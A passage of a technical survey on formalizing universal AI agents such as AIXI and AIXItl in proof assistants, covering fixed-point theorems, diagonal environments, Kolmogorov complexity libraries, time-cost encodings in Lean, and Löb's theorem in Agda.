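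Carneiro proves Kleene's theorem slightly less directly, from a theorem of Rogers that Mathlib calls `fixed_point`. For any computable transformation $T$ of codes, there is a code $c$ such that $c$ and $T(c)$ compute the same partial function. Applying Rogers's theorem to the transformation that turns $c$ into `curry e c`, where `e` is a code for $f$, gives Kleene's theorem, which Mathlib calls `fixed_point₂`. In Rogers's theorem, $c$ and $T(c)$ can be different codes. For example, a transformation that wraps every code in one more `comp` never returns a code unchanged.

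### An environment that rewards the opposite action

In the following example, which comes from no published formalization, histories and actions are numbers.

```lean
open Nat.Partrec (Code)

structure Agent where
  code  : Code
  total : ∀ h, (code.eval h).Dom

def Agent.act (A : Agent) (h : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  (A.code.eval h).get (A.total h)

def reward (c : Code) (h a : ℕ) : Part ℕ :=
  (c.eval h).map fun p => if a = p then 0 else 1

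theorem agent_loses (A : Agent) (h : ℕ) :
    reward A.code h (A.act h) = Part.some 0 := by
  have e : A.code.eval h = Part.some (A.act h) :=
    Part.eq_some_iff.mpr (Part.get_mem (A.total h))
  simp [reward, e]
```

An `Agent` is a code together with a proof that the code halts on every history. `act` runs the code and returns its output. `reward`, the environment's rule, runs the code `c` on the history `h` to get a prediction `p`, then returns 0 if the action `a` equals `p` and 1 if it doesn't. With two actions, 0 and 1, this rewards the opposite of whatever the agent does. The result of `reward` has type `Part ℕ` because the run might never end.

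The theorem is that every agent receives 0 at every history. A code that halts on `h` has exactly one output there, which is both the agent's action and the environment's prediction. The agent's total reward is therefore 0 however long the game lasts.

A different agent can easily do well in the environment that runs `c`. Let `flip` be a program that swaps 0 and 1. The agent `comp flip c` always does the opposite of `c`, so it earns 1 at every step in that environment, but it earns nothing in the environment that runs its own code, `comp flip c`.

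The universal machine makes the rule programmable, so for each total agent there is a computable environment where that agent loses and another computable agent gets all the reward. No computable agent can therefore do well in all computable environments. The idea is much older than Lean. Sterkenburg's thesis on universal prediction begins with Putnam's diagonal argument, which defeats any computable prediction method by constructing a sequence that always does the opposite of what the method predicts. The argument does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI has no code for a computable environment to run.

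### An agent that tries to win

Suppose the agent has the environment's program. That program contains the agent's program, which would then have to contain the environment's program, and so on. Kleene's theorem resolves this regress, because the agent can access its own code and compute the environment's code from it. The agent's specification $f(c,h)$ may therefore use both programs.

An agent that chooses actions by simulating its environment may never output one. Suppose it simulates the environment's response to action 0, takes action 0 if the reward is 1, and takes action 1 otherwise. By Kleene's theorem, some code $c$ follows this rule with its own code in the simulated environment. If $c$ outputs 0 on some history, then the simulation gave reward 0 for action 0, so $c$ must output 1 by the rule. If $c$ outputs anything else, the simulation gave reward 1, so $c$ must output 0. Both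 cases are contradictory, so $c$ never outputs anything. The simulated environment runs a copy of $c$, which starts the same simulation again.

No `Agent` can have this code, because nobody can prove the required `total` field. The environment doesn't halt either, so the would-be winner gets no reward at all, not even 0. If the agent instead gives up on the simulation after a fixed amount of fuel and takes a default action, it becomes total, and by the theorem it loses. (Step-limited evaluation has complications of its own, which the section on AIXItl covers.)

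A problem arises when the agent runs itself on the same history it is trying to respond to. Reading its own code causes no problem here, since a program can print its own number and halt.

### The same game with bare functions

If agents are functions, the theorem is even shorter:

```lean
def rewardF (π : ℕ → ℕ) (h a : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  if a = π h then 0 else 1

theorem policy_loses (π : ℕ → ℕ) (h : ℕ) :
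    rewardF π h (π h) = 0 := by
  simp [rewardF]
```

`rewardF` gives a reward of 0 if the action equals the policy's output. The theorem states that a policy always gets 0 when `rewardF` is defined using that same policy. The construction has no evaluator, and the question of halting does not arise.

An ordinary environment takes a history and an action, and its type doesn't mention the agent. Someone has to add the function `π` as an argument by hand. No ordinary event in the environment could supply it, because a function can't appear in a memory or a history made of numbers. The code version also takes `c` as an argument, but `c` is a number, so an environment could find it by scanning the agent's memory.

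The function version also applies to every policy, including AIXI's, but it doesn't show that AIXI always fails in some simple environment. With two actions, `rewardF π` is computable only if `π` is, because checking whether action 0 is rewarded reveals what `π` does. The environment that defeats AIXI in this way is therefore uncomputable, and so isn't among the environments that AIXI is supposed to handle. When the agent is computable, the environment that defeats it is computable too, and does belong to that class.

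We can't fix this by stating in Lean that `rewardF` is computable as a function of the policy. `Computable` requires its inputs to have a numbering, and functions have none, so the statement is not well-typed.

### Where the computability predicate misleads

The ten-step agent of the previous section was trivially `Computable`, and Carneiro proves that every function on a finite type is too. One such function maps each of the first thousand codes to whether it halts on input 0, and we may never learn all of its values. A substantial theorem about finite-horizon agents therefore has to require one program that takes the horizon as an input and works for all horizons.

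`Computable π` means only that there is a code for the policy `π`. A subtler mistake is to read it as saying that the agent is a particular code. Every computable policy has infinitely many codes, since we can pad any code the way we padded `agentC` to get `agentD`. So "some program for this policy has more than a thousand constructors" is true of every computable policy and doesn't describe any particular agent.

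The opposite-action environment uses only the code's outputs, so it treats two codes with the same outputs alike. An environment that penalizes agents for longer code can treat them differently, so a theorem about it must specify the code, as the `Agent` structure does. *Partial Functions and Recursion in Univalent Type Theory* (2020) develops "computability as structure", in which a function comes with a description of a machine that computes it.

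Mathlib often leaves this structure out. In *Oracle Computability Theory*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Park (2026) describes having this problem when he formalized results about relative computability. For example, Mathlib proves that folding a primitive recursive operation over a list is primitive recursive, but the program that computes the fold appears only inside the proof. Park needed a function that takes the code of an operation and returns the code of the fold, so he had to repeat the construction. His own library defines each code explicitly and then proves what it does. Carneiro replied that Mathlib mostly follows this principle already, and that the early examples don't because `Code` comes so late in the library. A theorem about agents that write or modify other agents needs functions that take code and return code.

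Proofs of computability are also laborious. Jia Ming (2020), in *more primrec examples?*, proved that factorials are primitive recursive by assembling the function from recursion, multiplication and the operations that unpack pairs, then showing by induction that the result equals Lean's ordinary factorial. The opposite-action rule must be proved computable in Lean the same way. Even changing types takes work. SnO2WMaN (2025), in *ComputablePred from Nat to α*, wanted to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from the halting problem, but had a proof about sets of numbers, while Mathlib's result is about codes.

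*Automating proofs for computability* (Palalansoukî, 2023) asked why proofs of computability weren't automated, and the answer was that nobody was working on that part of Mathlib. There is also a technical obstacle. Lean can't state that every function with an executable definition is `Computable`, because executability is a property of how the definition is written. In the discussion that Kjos-Hanssen (2024) began in *by decide implies Computable*, Carneiro said that a tactic (a program that writes proofs) could handle one concrete function at a time, but that its author would basically have to compile all of Lean down to Turing machines or partial recursive functions.

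### A library for Solomonoff-style agents

The $K$ in AIXI's weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ stands for Kolmogorov complexity. Alexey Milovanov's Lean library is the nearest thing to a foundation for formalizing such agents. It builds on `Partrec` and represents a decompressor $D$ as a partial function that turns descriptions into strings. The complexity of a string $x$ is then

$$K_D(x)=\min\{|p| : D(p)=x\}$$

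where $|p|$ is the length of the description $p$. When he announced the library, Milovanov (2026), in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, listed the invariance theorem among its main results. It states that there is a universal decompressor $U$ such that, for every computable decompressor $D$, some constant $c_D$ satisfies $K_U(x)\le K_D(x)+c_D$ for all strings $x$. He had also proved that no program computes $K_U$. The proof follows Berry's paradox. If a program could compute complexity, a short program could search for the first string with complexity above a million and print it, and that string would have a short description after all.

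The constant $c_D$ causes a problem similar to the one with finite domains. For any finite set of strings, some universal decompressor makes their complexity tiny. A theorem that holds up to a constant therefore implies nothing about AIXI's first hundred actions unless it also fixes the decompressor.

The library has grown quickly. According to Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* (Reservoir is an index of Lean packages), it now includes Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction on which AIXI rests. It also covers a predictor that uses one hypothesis at a time. After seeing the data $x$, this predictor picks the computable probability measure $Q$ with the lowest score

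$$3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$$

The first term penalizes complicated hypotheses, and the second penalizes hypotheses that gave the data a low probability. If the data come from a computable source, the predictions converge to the true probabilities on every sequence that is random for that source. While formalizing his published proof of this result, Milovanov found a counterexample to one of its lemmas.

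The project also states some limits. Reservoir's earlier description, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, written when the library used Lean 4.31, called the part on algorithmic probability "an actively developed formalization layer". It explicitly did not claim exact versions of the coding theorem, which relates a string's complexity to the probability that a random program outputs it. The newer description refers readers to a table showing which parts of a standard textbook the library covers. In both versions, the incompleteness results assume an abstract interface for formal systems, which nobody has yet connected to a concrete system of arithmetic.

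Other people can build on the library. *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (2026) takes standard complexity estimates from the library and proves its own results in Lean. But the results Milovanov lists are about strings and sequences, and AIXI also needs discounted rewards, the alternating sums and maxima, and environments that respond to actions. The finished agent would not fit the `Agent` structure above, because no code computes it.

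Other proof assistants have similar projects. *On the formalisation of Kolmogorov complexity* proves the invariance theorem and uncomputability in HOL4, and gives universal artificial intelligence as one of its motivations. In *Exploring randomness computably*, Trucchi, Kirst and Forster present a Rocq project on complexity and random sequences.

### Doing without codes in Rocq

Much of the work above goes into proving that obviously programmable functions are programmable. Synthetic computability avoids this by working in a logic, such as Rocq without extra axioms, where every definable function is programmable. A property of numbers then counts as decidable if some function returns true for the numbers that have it and false for the rest, with no codes or numberings involved. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) credits Richman and Bauer with the idea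 and Forster, Kirst and Smolka with bringing it to constructive type theory. Several projects that use this approach have since merged into a Rocq library of undecidability proofs.

That every definable function is programmable is a fact about Rocq, which Rocq itself doesn't prove. To use it inside a proof, one assumes an axiom called Church's thesis:

$$\forall f:\mathbb{N}\to\mathbb{N}\;\;\exists c\;\;\forall n,\quad \mathrm{eval}\,c\,n=f(n)$$

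According to *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020), the axiom is consistent with a closely related constructive type theory, and probably conflicts only with the combination of classical logic and choice. In classical logic, each code either halts on input 0 or doesn't. Choice turns these answers into a function that maps each code to 0 or 1. The axiom then gives a program that computes this function, and that program would solve the halting problem.

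Lean's classical choice yields both ingredients, so it refutes the axiom, and Kjos-Hanssen's thread contains a short Lean proof that not every function is computable. The literature is less clear on whether the axiom is safe in Lean without classical choice. Carneiro warns of a diagonalization problem even then, while Forster wrote in Kjos-Hanssen's thread that it "is a fine axiom". They may have different versions in mind. The axiom above asserts only that a code exists. A stronger version that returned a code as data for every function would be contradictory in Lean even without choice. Equal functions would get equal codes, so a program could compare any function with the constant 0 by comparing two numbers, which is enough to solve the halting problem.

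For the opposite-action game, the axiom would make `rewardF` about as good as the code version. Every policy would have a program, so every policy would lose in a computable environment, and the proof would still take one line. An environment that reads the agent's code would still need to be given that code, because the weaker axiom provides no function from policies to programs.

The main drawback is that the statements no longer mention computability. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* studies a theorem about models of arithmetic whose addition or multiplication is computable. Its synthetic version doesn't mention computability, and assuming that only one of the operations is computable would require a separate notion of computability. A comparison between AIXI and its computable approximations would have the same problem. Under Church's thesis, AIXI can't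 be a function from histories to actions. It would have to be a relation that specifies the right action without providing a way to find it.

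## AIXItl and the encoding of limits on time and memory

No program can compute AIXI, so at best we can run an approximation to it with limited resources. Hutter proposed one, now called AIXItl, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The main theorem about AIXItl compares it with every program up to a given length and running time, but Lean's function types don't record a program's length or running time.

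### How AIXItl chooses an action

The obvious way to limit AIXI's time and memory is to keep its formula but restrict the mixture to environments whose programs have length at most $l$ and run for at most $t$ steps. Hutter tries this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and finds it useless in practice, because the agent still plans by brute force and the guarantee only compares it with other agents that do the same. In chess, a brute-force planner given a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

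AIXItl searches over agents instead. In each cycle $k$, a candidate program $p$ reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $w_k$, its estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. If AIXItl simply followed the highest estimate, a worthless program that always printed a huge number would win. Hutter therefore requires a proof that the program never overestimates:

$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\;:\;\text{for every cycle } k \text{ and history } h,\quad w_k^p(h)\le V_k^{p\xi}(h)$$

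Here $V_k^{p\xi}(h)$ is the expected future reward of following $p$, according to AIXI's mixture $\xi$. VA stands for "valid approximation". With a third limit, $l_P$, on the length of proofs, the algorithm is:

1. Go through all strings of length $l_P$ and keep each program $p$ for which some string is a proof of VA($p$).
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. If a program doesn't answer in time, set its estimate to 0 and its action to anything.
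4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, observe the result, and return to step 3.

Good candidates exist because a program can approach the optimal value from below, although it can't compute that value. If the program stops after a fixed number of steps, its estimate is provably not too high, and with enough steps the estimate gets as close to the optimal value as one likes.

The setup takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$. If proofs are limited to $l_P = 1{,}000$ bits, or about 125 characters of text, the setup takes around $10^{307}$ steps.

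Hutter's theorem covers any program $p$ that satisfies the limits and has a short enough proof of VA($p$). AIXItl's highest estimate is at least as high as $p$'s in every cycle and after every history, because it is the largest in a finite list that includes $p$'s estimate.

AIXItl can earn less than $p$ without violating the theorem. Suppose (the example isn't Hutter's) that only two programs survive the first two steps, and that the only reward comes after the second action. Program A has a plan worth 0.9. It estimates 0.9 in the first cycle and 0 in the second, which VA allows because an estimate may be too low. Program B estimates 0.1 in both cycles and would earn exactly that from wherever it takes over. AIXItl follows A in the first cycle, then switches to B and earns 0.1, although A alone would have earned 0.9. The theorem still holds because AIXItl's estimates, 0.9 and then 0.1, are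 at least as high as A's.

Hutter warns that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their outputs with high estimates, and that a program may be unable to continue a plan that another one started. Even so, naming a formalized version of the theorem "AIXItl is optimal" would be misleading, because the theorem only states a fact about maxima.

### What a formalization must contain

A formal version of the agent and its theorem needs at least:

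- programs as data, with a length and a working memory that lasts from one cycle to the next
- the cost of running a program for one cycle
- the value $V_k^{p\xi}$, a real number that no program can compute exactly
- a formal logic as data, in which VA($p$) is a sentence and proofs have a length
- a proof that this logic proves VA($p$) only for programs that satisfy it
- a rule for ties, and a choice of action for programs that run out of time
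- the length and running time of AIXItl itself, for the theorem's claims about them

The limit $l$ applies to the program's text, not its working memory. A machine can write to at most one new cell per tape in each step, so $t$ limits how much memory a program adds per cycle, but its total memory can keep growing as long as the agent runs.

Most of the difficulty is in the second item. A small agent, which comes from no published formalization, makes the options easier to compare. Its history is a list of observations, each of which is `true` if an alarm sounded. It stays (`false`) until there has been an alarm, and then goes (`true`):

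```lean
def sentry : List Bool → Bool
  | []     => false
  | o :: h => o || sentry h
```

`sentry` stays on an empty history. Otherwise, it goes if the first observation is an alarm or if it would go given the rest of the list.

### Steps of a Turing machine

Mathlib has a type `TM2ComputableInPolyTime ea eb sentry`, where `ea` and `eb` are encodings of the inputs and outputs as strings. Each element contains a machine, a polynomial, and a proof that the machine outputs the right string within the number of steps the polynomial gives for the input's length. The machine stores its data on stacks. To compute `sentry`, it can remove one observation per step, track whether any was an alarm, and write its answer when none are left. If each observation is encoded as one symbol, a history of length $n$ takes $n+1$ steps.

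According to Mathlib's *Computable functions*, one step may contain several pushes and pops. A machine that removes ten observations at a time needs about a tenth as many steps as one that removes them singly. This doesn't affect whether the running time is polynomial, but it matters for a fixed limit such as "at most 500 steps", which is the kind AIXItl uses. Longer steps need longer programs, so AIXItl's limit $l$ on program length would restrict how much a machine could do in one step, but Mathlib's definition doesn't measure a machine's length.

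The encoding also needs checking, because Mathlib requires only that decoding undo it. Neither direction has to be computable, so we could encode each history as AIXI's next action followed by the history itself. A machine could then compute AIXI in polynomial time by reading the first symbol, clearing the rest and outputting the action.

Little theory exists about Mathlib's definition of polynomial time. An older copy of *Computable functions* proves that the identity function is computable in polynomial time, using a machine that halts immediately. *Polynomial Time Computations*, a page from a Lean cryptography library, says that its approach would need more background theory about the definition to be usable in practice. Weber and Dvořák (2024) discussed how to state the P versus NP problem in Lean. Weber expected defining NP to be fairly trivial, but called his attempt "a mess" six days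 later.

### Fuel

With `evaln`, Mathlib's evaluator with fuel, a cutoff takes one line:

```lean
def runFor (t : ℕ) (c : Code) (h : List Bool) : ℕ :=
  (c.evaln t (Encodable.encode h)).getD 0
```

`runFor` turns the history into a number, runs the code `c` on it with fuel `t`, and returns 0 (stay) if there is no result. This is the rule in step 3 of AIXItl. If `c` is a code for `sentry`, `runFor t c` is the bounded version of `sentry`.

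But as with `agentC`, fuel is a poor measure of time, and the mismatch is far worse for histories. The fuel must exceed the input, and the numbers Mathlib uses to encode lists grow extremely fast. Histories without an alarm, from length 0 to length 7, are encoded as 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 and 210,066,388,901. So no code can respond to seven observations without an alarm using less than 210 billion units of fuel, while the Turing machine needs eight steps. Fuel is closer to a memory limit, because it bounds the size of every number the program handles.

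The Isabelle file *Theory Universal* notes that the definition of partial recursive functions has no notion of a step, and supplies one by simulating the functions on an abstract machine. Mathlib's *Modelling partial recursive functions using Turing machines* also describes a suitable machine, whose work between steps has a bound that depends only on the size of the program. A formalization of AIXItl could count those steps instead of fuel.

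### A monad that counts

Both these encodings require someone to write the agent in an awkward language. A cost monad lets them write ordinary Lean and record its resource use alongside. In *CSLib*, the white paper for a computer science library in Lean, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose a type `TimeM α`, which pairs a result `ret` of type `α` with a number `time`. Chaining two computations adds their times, and the command `tick` adds 1.

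```lean
def sentryT : List Bool → TimeM Bool
  | []     => return false
  | o :: h => do
      TimeM.tick
      let rest ← sentryT h
      return (o || rest)
```

This is the same agent with one tick per observation. A short induction shows that its time equals the length of the history. Barrett and colleagues use the same method to state that merge sort makes at most $n\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ comparisons on a list of length $n$. Their code ticks only for comparisons, so splitting the list in half adds no ticks.

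The second version of the agent has no ticks at all:

```lean
def sentryFree (h : List Bool) : TimeM Bool :=
  return sentry h

theorem sentryFree_time (h : List Bool) :
    (sentryFree h).time = 0 := rfl
```

`sentryFree` calls the original function and returns its answer. The theorem states that `sentryFree` takes no time, and Lean accepts it by unfolding the definitions. Any function can go inside `return`, including AIXI's policy, which is defined by classical choice, so AIXI also runs in time 0 in this encoding.

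Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that users can get the ticks wrong, and that the method cannot directly prove that *no* algorithm solves a problem faster than some bound. This makes the method unsuitable for AIXItl, whose theorem is about all programs that run within time $t$. If "program" meant a function into `TimeM`, every policy would satisfy the limit. Barrett and colleagues plan to add explicit machine models and query models later.

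### Costs in types

Dependent types can carry the limit itself. One way is to pair a `TimeM` computation with a proof that its time is at most `t`, but this relies on the same ticks. A better way is to give the agent no access to its history except through an operation that costs something:

```lean
inductive Ask : ℕ → Type where
  | act  {t : ℕ} (a : Bool) : Ask t
  | look {t : ℕ} (i : ℕ) (next : Bool → Ask t) : Ask (t + 1)

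def sentryA : (n : ℕ) → Ask n
  | 0     => .act false
  | n + 1 => .look n fun o => if o then .act true else sentryA n
```

An element of `Ask t` is an agent that looks at no more than `t` observations. It can act immediately, or look at observation `i` and continue based on what it sees. `sentryA n` looks backwards through `n` observations, goes at the first alarm, and stays if it finds none. Lean checks the limit when it checks the type, so no separate proof is needed.

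Lower bounds on the number of looks are now meaningful. An agent with only $n-1$ looks must skip some observation of a quiet history, so it gives the wrong answer either on that history or on the one that differs only in having an alarm at the skipped observation. But computation is still unlimited, so an agent that has looked at all $n$ observations can act on any function of them, computable or not.

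Liquid Haskell, an extension of Haskell, also attaches logical conditions to types. *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (2026) uses it for programs that make random choices. An automated solver checks the conditions, so a reader has to trust the solver as well as the cost model.

| Encoding | Cost of seven quiet observations | What a reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine steps | 8 | the machine model, the division into steps and the encoding of histories |
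| Fuel | over 210 billion | the numbering, and that fuel limits the intended resource |
| Cost monad | 7 or 0 | the position of every tick |
| `Ask` | 7 | that looking is the only cost that matters |

### A lookup table is a fast program

Even a bound on actual machine steps may not exclude any agents, because the lookup table that makes every ten-cycle agent `Computable` is also fast. Suppose the theorem is that some program computes the same function as the agent and answers within $n+1$ steps on a history of $n$ symbols. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are 349,525 histories on which a ten-cycle agent may have to act. A machine can have a separate internal state for each of them, move to the right one as it reads, and output a stored action. The theorem is therefore true of every such agent, including ten-cycle AIXI.

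The limit $l$ makes this harder in AIXItl. There are $2^{349{,}525}$ ways to fill in the table, but only about $2^{1001}$ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so almost none of these policies has a program that short. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses the trade-off for the digits of π, which a short program can compute slowly and a long one quickly. A formalization that kept $t$ and dropped $l$ would lose the comparison on every finite domain. Requiring one program for all lifetimes also works here, as does stating the time limit for one particular code.

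### Thresholds nobody has computed

Many theorems hold only "for all sufficiently large limits". Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Consider an agent that checks the even numbers up to $t$ and goes if it finds an exception. For all sufficiently large $t$, it goes if and only if the conjecture is false. The Lean proof works for any property `bad`:

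```lean
theorem eventually_right (bad : ℕ → Prop) :
    ∃ T, ∀ t ≥ T, (∃ m ≤ t, bad m) ↔ (∃ m, bad m) := by
  by_cases h : ∃ m, bad m
  · obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
    exact ⟨m, fun t ht =>
      ⟨fun ⟨k, _, hk⟩ => ⟨k, hk⟩, fun _ => ⟨m, ht, hm⟩⟩⟩
  · exact ⟨0, fun t _ =>
      ⟨fun ⟨k, _, hk⟩ => ⟨k, hk⟩, fun h' => absurd h' h⟩⟩
```

The theorem states that there is a threshold `T` beyond which a search up to `t` finds a bad number if and only if one exists. The proof sets the threshold to a bad number if there is one, and to 0 otherwise. We don't know which case applies to Goldbach's conjecture, so the theorem gives us no reason to trust the agent at any particular limit.

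The problem is worse for AIXItl. Hutter expects its behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. Even if somebody proved that, for each history, AIXItl takes AIXI's action whenever the limits are large enough, no program could compute how large they have to be. If one could, running AIXItl with those limits would compute AIXI, which is incomputable.

When a threshold or constant *is* computable, the remedy is to state it. The Lean version of *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) gives explicit constants where the text uses O-notation, which hides constant factors. Schlesinger's Lean library *Complexitylib* (2026) proves an exact bound for each construction, then derives the asymptotic bound from it.

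### Machine-checked running times

Most large projects on verified running time have aimed at the Cook–Levin theorem. It concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The theorem states that this problem is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, counted the lines each project needs to prove it, leaving out imported libraries:

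| Project | Proof assistant | Basis | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gäher and Kunze | Rocq | lambda calculus | 19,658 |
| Balbach | Isabelle | multi-tape Turing machines | 43,946 |
| *Complexitylib* | Lean | multi-tape Turing machines | 29,693 |
| Senellart and Gnatenko | Lean | logical formulas | 6,262 |

Senellart and Gnatenko get the shortest proof by avoiding running time for most of it. They define NP as the class of problems that a certain kind of logical formula can express, then prove that this definition agrees with one based on a machine model. Their library has 212,000 lines and 73 completeness theorems. This approach leaves the library without a cost model, so it can't express that a program answers within $t$ steps and is of little use for AIXItl.

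They also quote Forster, Kunze and Wuttke, who built a framework for Turing machines in Rocq and concluded, after about 19,000 lines, that Turing machines are "inherently infeasible" as a basis for formalizing computability or complexity theory. *Complexitylib* is good evidence that this was too pessimistic. It includes proofs of the time hierarchy theorem, that machines can solve more problems when given more time, and the PCP theorem, a famously difficult result about checking proofs by reading a few randomly chosen bits. It measures memory as well as time, and its machines and CSLib's can simulate each other with only a constant-factor slowdown.

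AI systems helped to write both *Complexitylib* and Senellart and Gnatenko's library, so people may not have read every proof. *Complexitylib* keeps its definitions and theorem statements in separate files because readers still have to check them by eye. This precaution seems justified, since Senellart and Gnatenko excluded other projects whose advertised results turned out to be unproved or vacuous.

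### The state of AIXItl

Nobody appears to have published a mechanized version of AIXItl, although *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report Hutter co-authored, calls Universal AI "theoretically well understood".

Many of the parts needed for AIXItl exist in Lean. According to Reservoir, Milovanov's library includes resource-limited machines and, in a separate part, Solomonoff induction. *Complexitylib* has a universal machine that can run the candidate programs. For the proof search, the library Foundation contains both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) builds on it. The claim that checking a proof takes polynomial time remains informal in that work, on the grounds that no Lean library provides a model of computation with complexity bounds, though *Complexitylib*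 now does.

The universal machine in *Complexitylib* runs other machines with a polynomial slowdown, but Hutter's cycle time of $2^l\cdot t$ allows only a constant-factor slowdown for each candidate program. A formalization that used the theorem as *Complexitylib* states it would therefore get a weaker bound, with some polynomial in $t$ in place of $t$. It would also need a definition of the value of a program in an environment that responds to its actions, and VA($p$) would have to be written as a sentence of the formal logic.

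## Löb's theorem in Agda, where an agent's reasoning is represented as data

Some agents act on what they can prove. Such an agent might press a button only after proving that the button is safe, or replace its own program only after proving that the new program reasons correctly. To state theorems about such agents, we need a way to express "A is provable", which logicians write as □A and read as "box A".

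It seems reasonable to want an agent that trusts its own proofs, meaning that it can prove □A → A for every sentence A. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any consistent agent whose reasoning meets a few standard conditions. If ⊢ A means that the agent's formal system proves A from no assumptions, the theorem is:

$$\text{if }\ \vdash \Box A \to A,\ \text{ then }\ \vdash A$$

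So if the system can prove that its proofs of A are reliable (□A → A), it can prove A itself. If it could prove □A → A for every A, it would prove 0 = 1. When A is "0 = 1", □A → A means that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem also holds if □A means "the agent knows A" instead of "A is provable", as long as knowledge meets the same conditions as provability.

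### Provability as an ordinary datatype

Agda, like Lean, treats propositions as types, so a first attempt to define provability might look like this:

```agda
data □ (A : Set) : Set where
  ev : A → □ A
```

`Set` is Agda's type of ordinary types. For each type `A`, the code declares a type `□ A` with one constructor, `ev`, which turns any proof of `A` into a proof of `□ A`. This seems right, because we show that something is provable by giving a proof of it.

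But this definition makes A and □A equivalent. `ev` takes A to □A, and since `ev` is the only constructor, unpacking an element of □A gives a proof of A. By Löb's theorem, A would then follow from A → A, which always holds, so every proposition would be provable, including false ones. The theorem is therefore unprovable for this box, unless Agda is inconsistent. The usual proof fails because it needs a proposition Ψ equivalent to Ψ → A. Agda rejects the definition of such a type, and postulating one for every A makes everything provable.

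Dropping the implication from □A to A is not enough if `ev`, which gives A → □A, remains as a postulate. Arithmetic has sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. In classical logic, either such a sentence or its negation is true, so if A → □A held for every A, arithmetic would prove one of them, which is a contradiction.

The mistake is a misuse of necessitation, the rule that allows the step from ⊢ A to ⊢ □A. The rule applies only when no assumptions remain. For example, we can assume A, conclude A, and discharge the assumption to get ⊢ A → A, and necessitation then gives ⊢ □(A → A). The invalid version assumes A, applies necessitation to get □A, and only then discharges the assumption, which yields ⊢ A → □A.

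An Agda function of type `A → □ A` permits the invalid version of necessitation, because one can apply it anywhere in a proof, even under assumptions. Agda cannot restrict a function to places where no variables are in scope. The solution is to represent the agent's sentences as data instead of using Agda's own propositions. If `Proof A` is the type of assumption-free proofs of the sentence A, then necessitation is a function from `Proof A` to `Proof (box A)`. The invalid version would be an element of a different type, `Proof (A ⇒ box A)`.

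### The proof in nine steps

The standard proof uses three properties of the box, the derivability conditions:

- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A.
- **Distribution:** ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **Internal necessitation:** ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also uses a fixed point, a sentence Ψ with ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → A). Suppose that ⊢ □A → A.

1. ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → A), which is half of the fixed point.
2. ⊢ □(Ψ → (□Ψ → A)), by necessitation.
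3. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → A), by distribution.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □A), by distribution again.
5. ⊢ □Ψ → □A, because internal necessitation supplies □□Ψ.
6. ⊢ □Ψ → A, by the supposition that □A → A.
7. ⊢ Ψ, by the other half of the fixed point.
8. ⊢ □Ψ, by necessitation.
9. ⊢ A, from steps 6 and 8.

Steps 2 and 8 apply necessitation only to sentences that the system has already proved without assumptions.

The fixed point comes from the diagonal lemma, which Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem in Coq*, derives as follows. Write ⌜F⌝ for the number that encodes a formula F. Let dg(x, y) express that y encodes the result of substituting the number x into the formula that x itself encodes. For any formula B(x), define

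$$F(x) = \exists y\,\bigl(\mathrm{dg}(x,y)\wedge B(y)\bigr),\qquad G = F(\ulcorner F\urcorner)$$

Substituting ⌜F⌝ into F produces G, so ⌜G⌝ is the only y that satisfies dg(⌜F⌝, y). G is therefore equivalent to B(⌜G⌝). If B(x) is "if x encodes a provable sentence, then A", G is the required Ψ. This is the same trick as `curry d d` in the proof of Kleene's theorem, with formulas instead of programs.

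A machine-checked version in Isabelle, Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, follows essentially the same steps and takes about 60 lines.

### Löb's theorem in twelve lines

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, represent sentences and proofs as data in Agda. This is their shortest version, with simpler names:

```agda
data Formula : Set where
  _⇒_ : Formula → Formula → Formula
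  box : Formula → Formula

data Proof : Formula → Set where
  löb : ∀ {X} → Proof (box X ⇒ X) → Proof X

⟦_⟧ : Formula → Set
⟦ A ⇒ B ⟧ = ⟦ A ⟧ → ⟦ B ⟧
⟦ box A ⟧ = Proof A

eval : ∀ {A} → Proof A → ⟦ A ⟧
eval (löb f) = eval f (löb f)
```

A `Formula` is an implication between two formulas or a box applied to one. Each formula `A` has its own type of proofs, `Proof A`, so Agda's type checker rejects a proof of the wrong formula. The only proof rule is `löb`, which turns a proof of "box X implies X" into a proof of X.

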